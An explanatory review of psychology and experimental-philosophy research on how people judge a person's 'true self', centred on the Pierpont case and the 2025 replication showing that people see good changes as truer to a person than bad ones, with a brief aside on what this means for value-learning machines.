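# Folk judgments of the "true self" and their moral bias

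## What do people mean by a person's true self?

In ordinary thought, a person's true self is the part of their mind that is who they really are, deep down. People rely on the idea when they advise a friend to be true to herself, or say that a man who has stopped drinking is himself again. Psychologists have studied it for decades. More recently, experimental philosophers, who run studies on how people apply philosophical concepts, have joined them in asking which parts of the mind people include in the true self and why.

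The case of Mark Pierpont, around whom the Yale philosopher and cognitive scientist Joshua Knobe built a 2011 *New York Times* essay, shows why the question is hard. Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a "cure" for their orientation. According to *What is my "true self"?*, a commentary on the essay from the Uehiro Centre, an ethics centre in Oxford, he was gay himself and fought constantly against desires he regarded as sinful. Many people would have told him to look within and be true to himself, but both the desire that would not go away and the conviction on which he had built his working life were his.

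Pierpont eventually stopped fighting. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay* reports that he joined the "ex-ex gay" movement, and WORLD's *Is it wrong to be certain?* describes a documentary, *Protagonist*, that presents him as one of four men who give up a role they had cast for themselves. This ending doesn't settle who he really was, because someone who thinks the conviction was the real Pierpont can accept the same facts and say that a good man was worn down by temptation.

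### Inside the person, outside the true self

Social psychologists have traditionally divided the causes of behavior into the situation and the person. That scheme doesn't separate Pierpont's desire from his conviction, since both lie inside him. In *The True Self*, a review of the research, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman argue that people also distinguish the true self from the rest of the person. Some of their examples come from fiction. In the musical *Grease*, Sandy puts on leather and a new manner to win over her peers. She is still Sandy, but the audience sees a performance, not the real Sandy. Scrooge is the same person before and after he turns from miser to benefactor, yet readers conclude that his true nature was generous.

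The same distinction applies to motives. To separate wanting from valuing, *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes feels an urge to start screaming. In a sense she wants to do both, but she values only the fairness. Strohminger and colleagues argue that people readily accept a bad motive as internal to a person but are reluctant to count it as part of that person's true self.

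The parts of a person outside her true self need not be fake. Some psychologists speak of a "false self", but Strohminger and colleagues instead describe a superficial or peripheral self, usually called the surface self, which includes things that really belong to the person but are not essential to who she is. They imagine a woman who wants to make a lot of money and also wants to create a beautiful work of art. She may regard both desires as her own but only the artistic one as part of her true self. If so, they expect that making the artwork will add to her sense of meaning in life in a way that getting rich will not.

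A few psychologists, including Carl Rogers, have held that a true self exists beneath the front a person puts up. Most of the research is about people's belief in a true self and leaves open whether one exists.

### Two simple answers

One old view, which Knobe traces to Plato and Aristotle in the 2013 talk *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, is that the conclusions a person reaches through clear, deliberate thought express her true self. On this view, if she then does something else, she has failed to act on who she is.

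Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, gave this answer its best-known modern framework in a 1971 paper on free will. He begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, and which many animals have. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker can want to stop wanting cigarettes. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) described the capacity behind this as a division of consciousness, in which a person can step back from what is going on in her mind, observe it, approve or disapprove of it, and want to stay as she is or to be different.

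The theory relies most on a kind of second-order desire that Frankfurt called a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Course notes from Pomona College quote his explanation. A creature he calls a wanton can feel torn between first-order desires but has no preference about which one prevails. The unwilling addict craves the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail. If the craving prevails instead, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him and that he took the drug against his will. This is puzzling because the craving is his own. Frankfurt explains that freedom of the will consists in a fit between a person's will and their second-order volitions, which the addict lacks.

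Frankfurt was writing about freedom, but Newman and colleagues apply his idea to the true self. They cite him and Aristotle for the view that if someone reflects carefully and decides that one of her desires is deeply wrong, the desire is not part of her true self. On this view, Pierpont's true self includes his convictions but not his desire for men, because he holds the convictions sincerely and they make him want to be rid of the desire. His desire is like the unwilling addict's craving. The Uehiro Centre commentary attributes a similar view to the philosopher David DeGrazia, quoting him as saying that "who we are has everything to do with what we value".

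Novelists and poets have often taken the opposite view. Newman and colleagues give the example of André Gide, whose novel *The Immoralist* appeared in 1902, and the Romantic trust in spontaneous feeling is similar. They see careful thought as getting in the way of the true self, which comes out in sudden impulses and flashes of emotion, when a person is overcome or, as Knobe says, completely drunk. Pierpont's desire outlasted everything he did to suppress it, and his church had taught him the ideas he used against it. On this view, being true to himself would mean giving up those ideas. Knobe suggested that the general public tends to favor this answer, while most philosophers favor reflection.

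To be consistent, someone who thinks the true self lies in reflection must accept that a man may have to resist urges she considers innocent in order to be true to himself. If she thinks it lies in feeling instead, she must accept that some people's true selves include stable, unchosen desires she finds appalling.

Pierpont's case cannot by itself show which view people hold. Someone who says that his desire for men is the real him may think that feelings in general reveal the person, or may simply see nothing wrong with the desire and object to the doctrine. To distinguish these explanations, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe included a reversed case in an experiment. As Knobe describes it, a secular humanist travels the world coaching people to overcome prejudice against gay people, but is troubled by his own disgust toward them, which he rejects. If the true self is reflection, each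 man's considered belief belongs to it in both stories, and if it is feeling, the belief belongs to it in neither. Many participants followed neither view, and their answers changed from one story to the other according to what they themselves thought morally good.

The Uehiro Centre's commentator thinks that Pierpont's desires and his religious commitments both define who he is, and that his identity is conflicted. He compares Pierpont to a shy person with a strong desire for company, who is arguably both shy and someone who longs for other people. This view leaves Pierpont without advice, since he would be true to himself whichever way he went. The commentator accepts that. He thinks people cannot learn how to live from a description of who they are, and that Pierpont would still have to ask which of his features are worth being faithful to. This position seems reasonable, though it lacks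 most of what people want from the idea of a true self when they tell a friend to be true to herself.

### How researchers measure the judgment

The most direct method is a forced choice. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, used it with 803 American participants to repeat two experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe. Each participant read short descriptions of someone unlike themselves whose behavior had changed, such as a neglectful parent who became caring or a caring parent who became neglectful. The participant then chose what had caused the change: the true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of this person's being"), the surface self ("the things that this person learned from society or others") or none of the above, with room to explain. Researchers then count how many of the four changes of a given type each participant attributed to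 the true self.

The wording of these definitions can itself influence how participants answer. Pierpont learned his doctrine from his church, so a participant who follows the printed wording has a reason to attribute it to his surface self before considering how much it means to him. The format also doesn't let participants answer "both", so Lee and Feldman added separate scales for the true self and the surface self, each running from 0 to 100. When a person had changed for the better, the average ratings were 68 for the true self and 47 for the surface self. These add up to 115, so at least some participants must have attributed the same change to both.

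Other researchers describe an inner conflict and ask how far people agree with a statement about it. In one experiment by Newman and colleagues, 54 undergraduates read about Jim, whose feelings about race pull him against his considered beliefs. They rated, from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), whether Jim's true self, "the person he really is deep down", was drawing him that way. They also rated the same statement about his feelings and about his beliefs. Participants agreed much more strongly that his feelings were drawing him that way (4.07 on average) than that his beliefs were (6.46). This matches the story, so careless reading is unlikely to explain their answers about his true self.

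In another of these experiments, the researchers avoided the phrase "true self" and asked participants to rate whether a woman who seems satisfied with her life feels very differently about it deep down than she does on the surface. People can answer that without a theory of true selves. But a hidden feeling may not be quite the same as a true self, and someone could believe in one without the other.

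A "no" on an agreement item can come from someone who finds the belief superficial or from someone who thinks true selves are nonsense, and the rating does not distinguish them. This problem came up when Knobe asked the audience at his talk whether a man's reflective belief was part of his true self. One listener asked what to answer if he rejected the whole notion. Knobe said the answer was no, because the belief could not then be part of it. Another listener asked about people who think the belief and the emotion both belong, and for them the answer was yes.

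A third approach asks about change instead of inner conflict. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked participants to imagine a man who had lost some part of his mind, such as all his memories from before an accident, and to judge whether he was still the same person. The reasoning is that whatever someone cannot lose without becoming somebody else must be essential to him. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) used a scale running from exactly the same to a completely different person. Some philosophers would object to such a scale because they think someone either is the same person or isn't. Strohminger answers that ordinary people do judge that a partly altered self can partly survive. Researchers could test Pierpont's case by taking away his faith in one version of the story and his desires in another, then comparing how much of him people think remains.

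Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that such research confuses identity with similarity, a criticism that *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* discusses. A man who turns cruel is very unlike his old self, but he is still the same man and still owes the money he borrowed. A participant who rates him a completely different person may only mean that he has changed a lot. The objection has limited force against research on the true self, because people's sense of how much a change matters is relevant to which features matter most to who someone is. Still, such ratings cannot replace a direct question about Pierpont in his preaching years, when nothing had changed and two of his motives were in conflict.

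### Why a machine would need an answer

A value learner is a machine that infers from people's behavior, statements or ratings what it should pursue on their behalf. This is difficult when a person's desires conflict. A value learner that tracked the unwilling addict would record him buying the drug again and again, and the simplest inference is that he wants it and would welcome help getting more. Designers who find that result perverse could naturally respond by telling the machine to defer to whichever level of desire truly represents the person. In the addict's case the instruction seems clear enough, because most people would say that his wish to be free of the craving represents him, and Frankfurt's theory implies the same.

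With Pierpont the same instruction is much less clear. The studies tested only people, so applying them to a machine is an inference. Suppose that in his preaching years Pierpont had asked such a machine to block every website where he might meet other men, while his browsing suggested that he still wanted to meet them. If the level that speaks for him is the one he endorses on reflection, the machine should install the block. If the phrase means what ordinary people mean by the true self, the result depends on whose judgments the machine learned from. It would probably hold back if it learned the phrase from people who see nothing wrong with his desires, and would probably install the block if it learned from people who share his convictions.

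## Do people see good changes as truer to a person than bad ones?

Pierpont is a hard case partly because he is at odds with himself. Newman, Bloom and Knobe took the inner conflict out of the first two experiments in their 2014 paper, *Value judgments and the true self*. They wrote stories about people who used to behave one way and now behave another, and left out what those people think about it. (The reversed version of Pierpont's case belongs to their third experiment, which put the conflict back.)

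### The original experiments

In Study 1, 130 people read twelve stories online. Each story asked the reader to imagine a man who differs from them in almost every way, including in his occupation and preferences, and then described a change in him. The differences presumably made it harder for readers to answer by thinking about themselves. In one story, some participants read about a deadbeat father who became a loving one, and others read about a loving father who became a deadbeat. Seven more stories also had two opposite versions, on topics that included drinking, terrorism, the treatment of ethnic minorities, and the conduct of a boss, a boyfriend, a businessman and a police officer. Each participant read four of these eight stories as changes for the better and four as changes for the worse. The other four stories were morally neutral, on topics such as Macs and PCs or cats and dogs.

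After each story, participants had to choose between the true self, the surface self and neither, and rated the person as he was after the change. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues reused six of the stories in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, which gives an example of the rating question. After reading that a man called Omar had begun to respect ethnic minorities, participants rated how faithful he now was to the "deepest, most essential aspects" of himself, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very much so).

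On both measures, participants saw more of the true self in good changes than in bad ones, and the effects were very large. Partial eta squared was 0.39 for the forced choice and 0.33 for the rating. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and gives roughly the share of variation in answers associated with whether the change was good or bad, after setting aside other sources of variation, such as some people choosing "true self" more often for every story.

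In Study 1, the researchers decided in advance which changes were good. Hardly anyone approves of neglectful fathers, so the result leaves open whether people attribute to the true self what they personally think is good or what everyone thinks is good. For Study 2, Newman, Bloom and Knobe chose changes that Americans disagree about and divided 201 new participants into liberals and conservatives. Four stories described changes in a conservative direction: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, and from indifference to patriotism. In the four stories with liberal changes, a person who denied global warming came to support the environment, a sexist came to treat men and women as equals, a greedy person became generous, and someone who vandalized abortion clinics stopped.

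Knobe had already described this result in a 2011 essay, and a Big Think post on the essay gives the wording of two of the stories. In one, Jim used to be homosexual but is now married to a woman and no longer has sex with men. Participants rated how much they agreed that there was "always something deep within Jim, calling him to stop", and that this true self then emerged. In the other, a liberal story, Ralph used to put making money above all else and now has a job that pays less and benefits others.

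Each political group saw the true self more in changes that suited its own politics, but this effect was small. Partial eta squared was 0.04, and its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.00 to 0.11. Lee and Feldman recalculated some of the comparisons from the published statistics and got slightly different numbers. They considered the differences minor but could not resolve them without the raw data.

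### Repeating them with 803 people

Caleb Reynolds, a reviewer of Lee and Feldman's replication plan, thought the 2014 paper was worth replicating because it reported large effects from fairly small samples and had some design weaknesses. His review appears in Chambers (2022), *Replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. Small samples are a reason for caution because they give imprecise estimates, and large estimates are the most likely to be published.

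Lee and Feldman ran the replication as a Registered Report, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. The editor, Chambers (2025), reports in his final assessment, *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, that none of the data existed before he accepted the plan. This order matters in research that uses stories and several outcome measures, because researchers who choose their analysis after collecting the data can usually find some effect.

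Lee and Feldman calculated that 40 participants would be enough to detect the effects in Study 1 if they were as large as the original paper reported. They needed 310 to detect the weaker effect in Study 2, more than the 201 Newman, Bloom and Knobe had tested. Following a rule of thumb for replications, Lee and Feldman multiplied 310 by 2.5 and aimed for 800. In 2022 they recruited 803 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person both studies in random order.

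They made few changes to the stories. They removed names and gender, so the deadbeat father became a parent, the boyfriend a romantic partner, and Amir, who lived in a culture that supports terrorism, "someone". They also asked participants to rate the morality of every change in Study 1, from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good), because the 2014 paper had assumed which changes were good and which were bad. Average ratings ranged from 67 to 84 for the good changes and from −51 to −84 for the bad ones, so participants agreed with the researchers' classification.

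The main results of Study 1 are these averages:

| Measure | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: number of "true self" answers out of four | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Is the person now being true to themselves? (1–9) | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Does the change reflect the true self? (0–100) | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Does the change reflect the surface self? (0–100) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

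On all three measures, participants linked good changes to the true self more than bad ones. In the forced choice, they attributed about 68 percent of good changes to the true self and about 54 percent of bad ones.

The effect was smaller than in 2014 by one measure and larger by another. Partial eta squared fell from 0.39 to 0.20 for the forced choice and from 0.33 to 0.22 for the nine-point rating. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, rose from 0.53 to 0.62 for the forced choice and from 0.56 to 1.24 for the rating. The rise in d is probably an artifact of how Lee and Feldman calculated it for Study 1. They treated the good and bad changes as if separate groups had read them, though every participant read both kinds. Their formula for Study 2 allows for repeated answers from the same person, and applying it to the Study 1 test results would give a d of about 0.31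 for the forced choice and 0.62 for the rating. The width of the original confidence intervals suggests that the 2014 figures also follow this formula. If so, the forced-choice effect shrank and the rating effect stayed about the same.

FORRT's replication atlas entry for the 2014 paper, *Value Judgments and the True Self*, lists one replication, by Lee and Feldman, and marks it successful. That seems right for the claim that people rate good changes as truer to a person than bad ones.

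### How much room is left for bad changes

Newman and colleagues made the stronger claim that, other things being equal, people will tend to see states they consider good as lying within the true self and states they consider bad "as lying outside of it". The replication supports the first half of this claim much better than the second. Participants attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self, and on the forced choice and the 0–100 scale they saw more of the true self in bad changes than in neutral ones.

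People seem to treat moral changes in general as closer to the core of a person than neutral ones, such as a switch from one kind of computer to another, and good moral changes as closer to the core than bad ones. Comparisons with neutral changes reflect both tendencies, which have opposite effects on how people judge a bad change. Neutral stories with more at stake, such as a change of career, would have made a better baseline, since few people see a preference for cats as a deep part of who someone is.

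On the nine-point scale, however, bad changes scored below neutral ones. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The forced choice is about what caused the change, whereas the nine-point scale is about whether the person is now being true to themselves. A participant could think that a parent's neglect came from deep within the parent and still deny that the parent is being true to themselves by giving in to it.

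Lee and Feldman's reply to the second round of reviews (*Reply to decision letter reviews*, Peer Community in Registered Reports) shows that their draft wrongly described people as less likely to see the true self in bad changes than in neutral ones. They corrected the sentence after a reviewer noticed a similar error nearby.

When participants rated each self separately, they attributed bad changes to the true self less than good ones, but they did not attribute bad changes to the surface self any more. Bad and good changes averaged 47.4 and 47.6 on the surface self, which is evidence against the idea that people excuse bad behavior by attributing it to the surface. On the forced choice, participants picked the surface self for about 44 percent of bad changes and 31 percent of good ones, but anyone who didn't want to pick the true self could choose only the surface self or "none of the above".

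Another reviewer, Cillian McHugh, pointed to evidence that seems to go against the pattern. In the first set of reviews that Chambers published, he says that Klein and O'Brien asked people how many times in a row someone would have to behave in a new way before they would accept that his moral character had changed. People needed fewer instances to accept a change for the worse than a change for the better. McHugh added that the comparison might not be direct, because those participants judged repeated behavior and Newman, Bloom and Knobe's judged a single change. The two findings are also compatible, because someone may quickly conclude that a kind man has become cruel and still think that cruelty is not who he really is.

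### The results story by story

Results differed greatly across the eight moral stories, which the averages don't show. Each participant read a given story in only one direction, so the two figures in each row below come from different groups of about 400 people. The percentages are calculated from Lee and Feldman's counts.

| Story | Chose "true self" when the change was good | Chose "true self" when the change was bad |
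|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Businessman | 78% | 51% |
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Parent | 72% | 63% |
| Ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Boss | 44% | 59% |

Participants chose the true self more often when the boss changed for the worse than when he changed for the better. For the romantic partner there was no reliable difference, as in 2014. The boss who changed for the better drew 180 "true self" answers and 224 "surface self" answers, although Lee and Feldman write that every good story drew more "true self" than "surface self" answers. Of the bad stories, only the one about drinking drew clearly more "surface self" answers.

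The gaps may follow a pattern. They are widest, at 26 to 31 points, for drinking, terrorism, policing and business, where it is easy to imagine an outside influence such as a drug, a recruiter or dishonest colleagues. They are narrow or reversed for the parent, the partner, the boss and the treatment of minorities, where a person mistreats somebody and no such influence comes to mind. The printed definition, which ties the surface self to what a person has learned from others, would encourage people to reason this way. It might also explain the result for the boss, because people learn how to manage others. This is only a guess from eight stories that were not designed to test it.

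On the nine-point rating, good changes scored higher than bad ones in all eight stories, although the gaps for the boss and the partner were small (d = 0.20 and 0.28). The rating question does not use the term "surface self", so the definition of that term could not put participants off. The reversal for the boss therefore probably reflects the forced-choice format at least as much as people's ideas about true selves.

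### Liberals and conservatives

Study 2 had the weakest result in 2014, but the effect was much stronger when the study was repeated. Partial eta squared for the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the kind of change depends on the participant's politics, rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Cohen's d rose from 0.19 to 0.83 for liberals and from 0.31 to 0.72 for conservatives.

On the nine-point scale, liberals rated the emergence of a true self at 6.11 for liberal changes and 4.89 for conservative ones, while conservatives rated it at 5.57 and 6.63. (Lee and Feldman swap the conservatives' two averages in one sentence, but their table and conclusion support the order given here.) The 160 participants who called themselves independents, an option the original study did not offer, rated the two kinds of change almost equally, at 5.75 and 5.64. Conservatives also gave higher ratings overall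 than liberals, 6.10 to 5.50, as they had in 2014.

Lee and Feldman don't establish why the effect grew so much, but several differences between the studies could have contributed. They let people choose "independent" or "other", which they expected to cut noise because the original study had made everyone pick a side. They also replaced a slider with the nine-point scale. About a decade passed between the two studies, and Americans may have come to disagree more sharply about these subjects.

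Liberals and conservatives disagreed more about conservative changes, where they differed by 1.74 points, than about liberal ones, where they differed by 0.54. The same pattern appears across a seven-step scale on which participants rated their own politics. From the extremely conservative to the extremely liberal, the average for conservative changes falls from 7.03 to 4.34, while the average for liberal changes rises only from 5.54 to 6.22. This is roughly what one would expect if people respond to what they think is good, because conservatives have little reason to object when someone becomes generous or stops vandalizing a clinic, even though participants saw these as liberal changes.

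That explanation depends on each side thinking its own changes were for the better, which Lee and Feldman did not measure. Andrew Christy, another reviewer, suggested checking this by having participants rate the morality of the Study 2 changes. In Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter reviews*, Lee and Feldman agree but then add a different question, about whether each change is liberal or conservative. Participants' answers matched the researchers' labels for all eight stories. It remains a plausible assumption that participants saw the changes that fit their politics as good.

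Some of the gap could also come from factual beliefs. A liberal who denies that something deep within Jim was calling him to stop having sex with men may think that sexual orientation does not change, and a religious conservative may think that everybody is born with a longing for God. Both would give the answers the researchers predicted without consulting their moral opinions. This objection is weaker for greed or sexism, where the facts are less disputed, and the two sides differed less on those stories. Study 1, where nearly everyone shared the same moral view, still shows an effect of goodness that such beliefs don't obviously explain.

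### Asking outright

The stories measure people's beliefs about true selves indirectly. Lee and Feldman also asked participants to rate two statements, that the true self is morally good and that it is morally bad, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). Reynolds had doubted that ordinary people think about "the true self" apart from any particular person, so the researchers asked separately about the participant's own true self and the average person's.

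Participants rated their own true self 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad, and the average person's 71.8 and 27.2. These differences are much bigger than any in the stories, but they are easy to overinterpret. Participants gave the ratings after reading twenty stories about people becoming better, worse or just different, which may have influenced their answers. Their ratings of themselves may also reflect vanity. Chambers notes that people overestimate their abilities and achievements too, which raises the question of whether the true self is special. The average person's rating is better evidence because vanity is less likely to affect how people rate others, and that rating is still high.

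Lee and Feldman suggest that a short scale like this could be useful in future research, because the stories are long and some participants found them confusing. But the two methods don't seem interchangeable. People who thought the average person's true self was good tended to rate good changes as truer to the person, but the correlation was only 0.28 on the nine-point scale and 0.12 on the forced choice. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 8 percent of the differences between participants. Many people evidently believe that human beings are good deep down but don't consistently apply that belief to the parent or the police officer in the stories.

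### Goodness or approval

Becoming a better parent is both morally good and socially expected. Lee and Feldman asked how well each change fit social norms, to see whether people connect the true self with social expectations. They treated this question as exploratory because there were reasonable arguments on both sides. People often think being true to yourself means defying others' expectations. One reviewer, Sergio Barbosa, expected a negative link because someone who conforms may only want to please others or avoid trouble.

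The correlations with true-self ratings were mostly positive and small. For good changes in Study 1, they were 0.15 on the nine-point scale, 0.13 on the 0–100 scale and −0.01 on the forced choice. In Study 2, they were 0.21 for liberal changes and 0.16 for conservative ones. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation, so it explains little of why people answer as they do. But these results count against the romantic idea that people look for a person's true self in rebellion.

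Lee and Feldman find this paradoxical, and suggest that seeing the true self as good might serve a social purpose by encouraging behavior that helps people live together. But people may instead care only about whether a change is good. Social norms would still correlate a little with the true self, because people think that good changes tend to follow norms. In Study 1, most correlations between ratings of norms and ratings of morality were between 0.40 and 0.70. To separate the effects of norms and morality, researchers would have to write stories in which a good change goes against what society expects, such as a person in a racist town who starts to treat everyone equally. Lee and Feldman call for experiments that manipulate norms directly.

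Surface-self ratings also had almost no relation to norms (0.05 for good changes and 0.07 for bad). This is odd if the surface self is what a person learned from society, and it is another sign that the printed definition doesn't match what people have in mind.

### Weak points in the stories and the samples

The people in these stories change completely within a sentence or two, with no reason given. Some of Lee and Feldman's participants complained that without knowing a person's motives, they had little basis for judging the true self, and Barbosa raised the same concern. Readers have to supply their own reasons, which may differ for good and bad changes. They may imagine that an alcoholic stopped drinking because he finally won a struggle, but that a man who started drinking did so because his wife died. In that case, part of the effect would come from the causes people imagine, and the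 effect would shrink if the stories gave the same cause in both directions.

Christy objected to defining the surface self by what a person has learned, and proposed wording such as "parts of the person that don't define who they really are". Lee and Feldman kept the original definition so that their results could be compared with the 2014 results, and listed it as a limitation. This was sensible for a replication, but it means both sets of forced-choice results have the same flaw.

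They also kept the stories in two fixed sets, though they disliked this feature. People who read about the boss improving therefore also read about the alcoholic, the parent and the treatment of minorities improving. The gap between good and bad changes was wider in one set (2.97 against 2.13) than in the other (2.47 against 2.16). Most of this difference probably comes from which stories were in which set, since the boss story alone lowers one of the averages a good deal. The direction was the same in both sets, but the size of the effect depends on which eight stories the researchers happened to write.

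Lee and Feldman accepted only people who had completed between 5,000 and 100,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk. Christy thought this odd because it excluded casual users, who would be more like the general public and less used to psychology experiments. Lee and Feldman replied that experienced workers understand the platform and take the work seriously. At their estimate of five to ten minutes per task, 5,000 tasks take more than 400 hours, and people with that much practice may well have seen similar stories before. Christy also wanted questions throughout the survey to test whether people had understood each story. Lee and Feldman thought the attention checks in the consent form at the start were sufficient. They had planned to exclude participants who reported poor English or not taking the survey seriously only if the expected results did not appear. They ran that analysis anyway, and it did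 not change the findings.

The 2014 samples were also online, and about 70 percent of the participants were women. These limits give little reason to doubt that Americans who answer surveys see good changes as truer to a person than bad ones, but they leave open whether anyone else does. De Freitas and colleagues noted that earlier studies had tested only adults in the United States, and that the result might therefore depend on an unusually hopeful view of other people.

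## How widely is the pattern shared?

If Americans see good changes as truer to a person because they think well of people in general, then Americans who think badly of people should not share the pattern. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in a 2018 paper. They measured misanthropy with the "faith in people" scale from the 1950s, on which participants rate how far they agree with five statements such as "If you do not watch yourself, people will take advantage of you".

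### Misanthropes

In the first experiment, 280 Americans read six of the stories from 2014, either all about men who changed for the better or all about men who changed for the worse. Some participants then rated how true each man was to his deepest self after the change, and others predicted whether he would go back to his old behavior. The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed man to relapse. Misanthropy made no detectable difference to the true-self ratings. Even people who scored above 5 out of 7 for misanthropy gave good changes an average of 5.92 and bad ones 4.10 on the nine-point scale. That gap of 1.82 points is slightly wider than the 1.58 points Lee and Feldman later found among Americans in general.

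This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The reported statistics imply that only 39 people were in the most misanthropic group and that roughly 130 answered the true-self question, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of misanthropy. The scale also measures wariness more than a view of human nature, and someone can be wary of other people while believing they are good deep down. De Freitas and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that "misanthropy only goes skin deep". People who think humans are fundamentally bad would be a harder test, but the scale doesn't identify them.

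Their second experiment, with another 280 Americans, avoided the phrase "true self". It relied on earlier evidence that people call someone weak-willed mainly when he acts against what they regard as his true self. Participants read about a robber or an assassin. In one version, John the assassin decides to quit, but the next day the money sways him and he kills again. In the other, he decides to carry on, but the feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for peaceful work. John goes against his decision both times, so anyone who thinks his true self is bad should see weakness mainly in the second version.

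Misanthropy again made no detectable difference. The 29 most misanthropic participants rated John's weakness at 6.31 on average in one version and 2.46 in the other, on a seven-point scale. The paper labels the higher figure "moral improvement", which would literally mean that misanthropes thought John weak for giving up murder. The authors conclude the opposite, so the labels probably either are reversed or refer to what John had decided to do. This experiment seems weaker evidence than the first, because calling someone weak-willed is a criticism, and people may not want to criticize a man for giving up murder, whatever they think of his true self.

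### Four countries

The second half of the paper tested whether the pattern holds across cultures. Psychologists often contrast "independent" cultures, such as the United States, where people tend to describe themselves by private inner traits, with "interdependent" ones, where they tend to describe themselves through relationships and roles. If the good-true-self pattern came from American individualism, it should weaken or disappear in interdependent cultures. De Freitas and colleagues therefore gave the twelve stories from 2014 to American online workers and to university students in Colombia, Singapore and Russia. They had the stories translated into Spanish and Russian, then back into English as a check, and gave the characters local names.

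Participants also completed twenty sentences beginning "I am". Coders who did not know the hypothesis counted how many answers described relationships and how many described private traits. In the table, a higher self-description score means a more interdependent self-image.

| Country | Participants analyzed | Self-description score | Good changes attributed to the true self (out of four) | Rating of good changes (1–9) |
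|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 119 | −0.06 | 2.51 | 6.65 |
| Colombia | 204 | 0.16 | 1.68 | 6.07 |
| Singapore | 102 | 0.15 | 1.77 | 6.14 |
| Russia | 126 | 0.41 | 2.15 | 5.99 |

In all four countries, participants linked good changes to the true self more than bad or neutral ones. The kind of change had a large effect everywhere, and the largest in the United States (partial eta squared was 0.27 to 0.38 for the forced choice and 0.32 to 0.49 for the rating). The gap between good and bad changes did not differ reliably across countries on either measure (p = 0.82 and 0.78). These p-values make a big difference between countries unlikely, but the researchers give no confidence interval to show how big a difference they could have missed.

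Americans attributed about 63 percent of good changes to the true self, and Colombians about 42 percent. Since the gap between good and bad changes was similar in both countries, Colombians must also have chosen the true self less often for bad changes. In all four samples, people attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, but Colombian and Singaporean students attributed most good changes to something else. The printed definition of the surface self may be one reason, since people who think of themselves through their relationships may more readily credit a man's reform to what others taught him.

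The samples also differed in ways other than country. The Americans were 36 on average and worked online for pay, while the students' average ages ranged from 21 to 25. An attention check at the start removed 40 percent of the Singaporeans but only 11 percent of the Americans, so the remaining Singaporeans were a more selected group. De Freitas and colleagues chose the countries to vary in religion, but they cite national figures, which may not describe the students sampled.

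Newer cross-cultural research mostly examines related questions. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, surveyed 654 people in the United States, China, India, Singapore and South Korea and found high endorsement of the idea that the best way to make decisions is to follow who you really are. This suggests that people outside the West find the idea of a true self intelligible and useful, but a person can want to follow her own true self without thinking that everybody else's is good. A larger study, described in PsyPost's *How culture and age shape the way people view their own morality*, is even less directly relevant because it measures how much people value moral traits in themselves.

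### Staying the same person

Supporters of the good-true-self pattern also cite research on personal identity, which asks whether a changed person is still the same. Strohminger and Nichols found in 2014 that participants thought losing or altering moral traits would change a person more than changes to personality, memories, preferences, perception or body. Strohminger and colleagues cite a later study in which relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, saw more change "deep down" in the patients than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease did. They also cite a 2016 study in which Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans ranked moral features as more central to a person than any other psychological trait. The Tibetan result is surprising because Buddhism explicitly denies that there is a self.

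The finding that morality matters more than memory to identity is less secure. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, asked 103 American adults how much a stranger called Chris would change if a pill altered one part of his mind, from 0 (the same person) to 100 (completely different). Changes to widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong, received an average rating of 43, below the midpoint of the scale. Memories and controversial moral beliefs, such as those about abortion, both averaged 36, and preferences averaged 27. The difference between shared moral beliefs and memories was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

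These studies compare moral traits with other traits, while the good-true-self pattern concerns the difference between good and bad traits. The two findings are compatible, but neither implies the other. For example, someone who thinks people are fundamentally selfish could agree that moral character is the core of a person.

Kevin Tobia's work comes closer because it varies the direction of the change. He used the story of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who reportedly became coarse and unreliable after an iron rod went through his skull. According to the summary in *My Friend’s True Self*, by Jirout Košová, Kopecký and colleagues, people who read the usual version tended to say that Gage was no longer the same person after the accident. People who read a reversed version, in which the accident made a bad man good, tended to say that he was still the same person.

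The good-true-self pattern predicts this result. If a bad man is good at his core, becoming good brings him closer to what he was all along, while a good man who turns bad loses something essential. But people may also judge a change for the worse to be bigger because they find it more alarming. Participants can also say that the reformed Gage is still Gage without thinking that his kindness was hidden inside him before the accident, which is what a true-self question is about.

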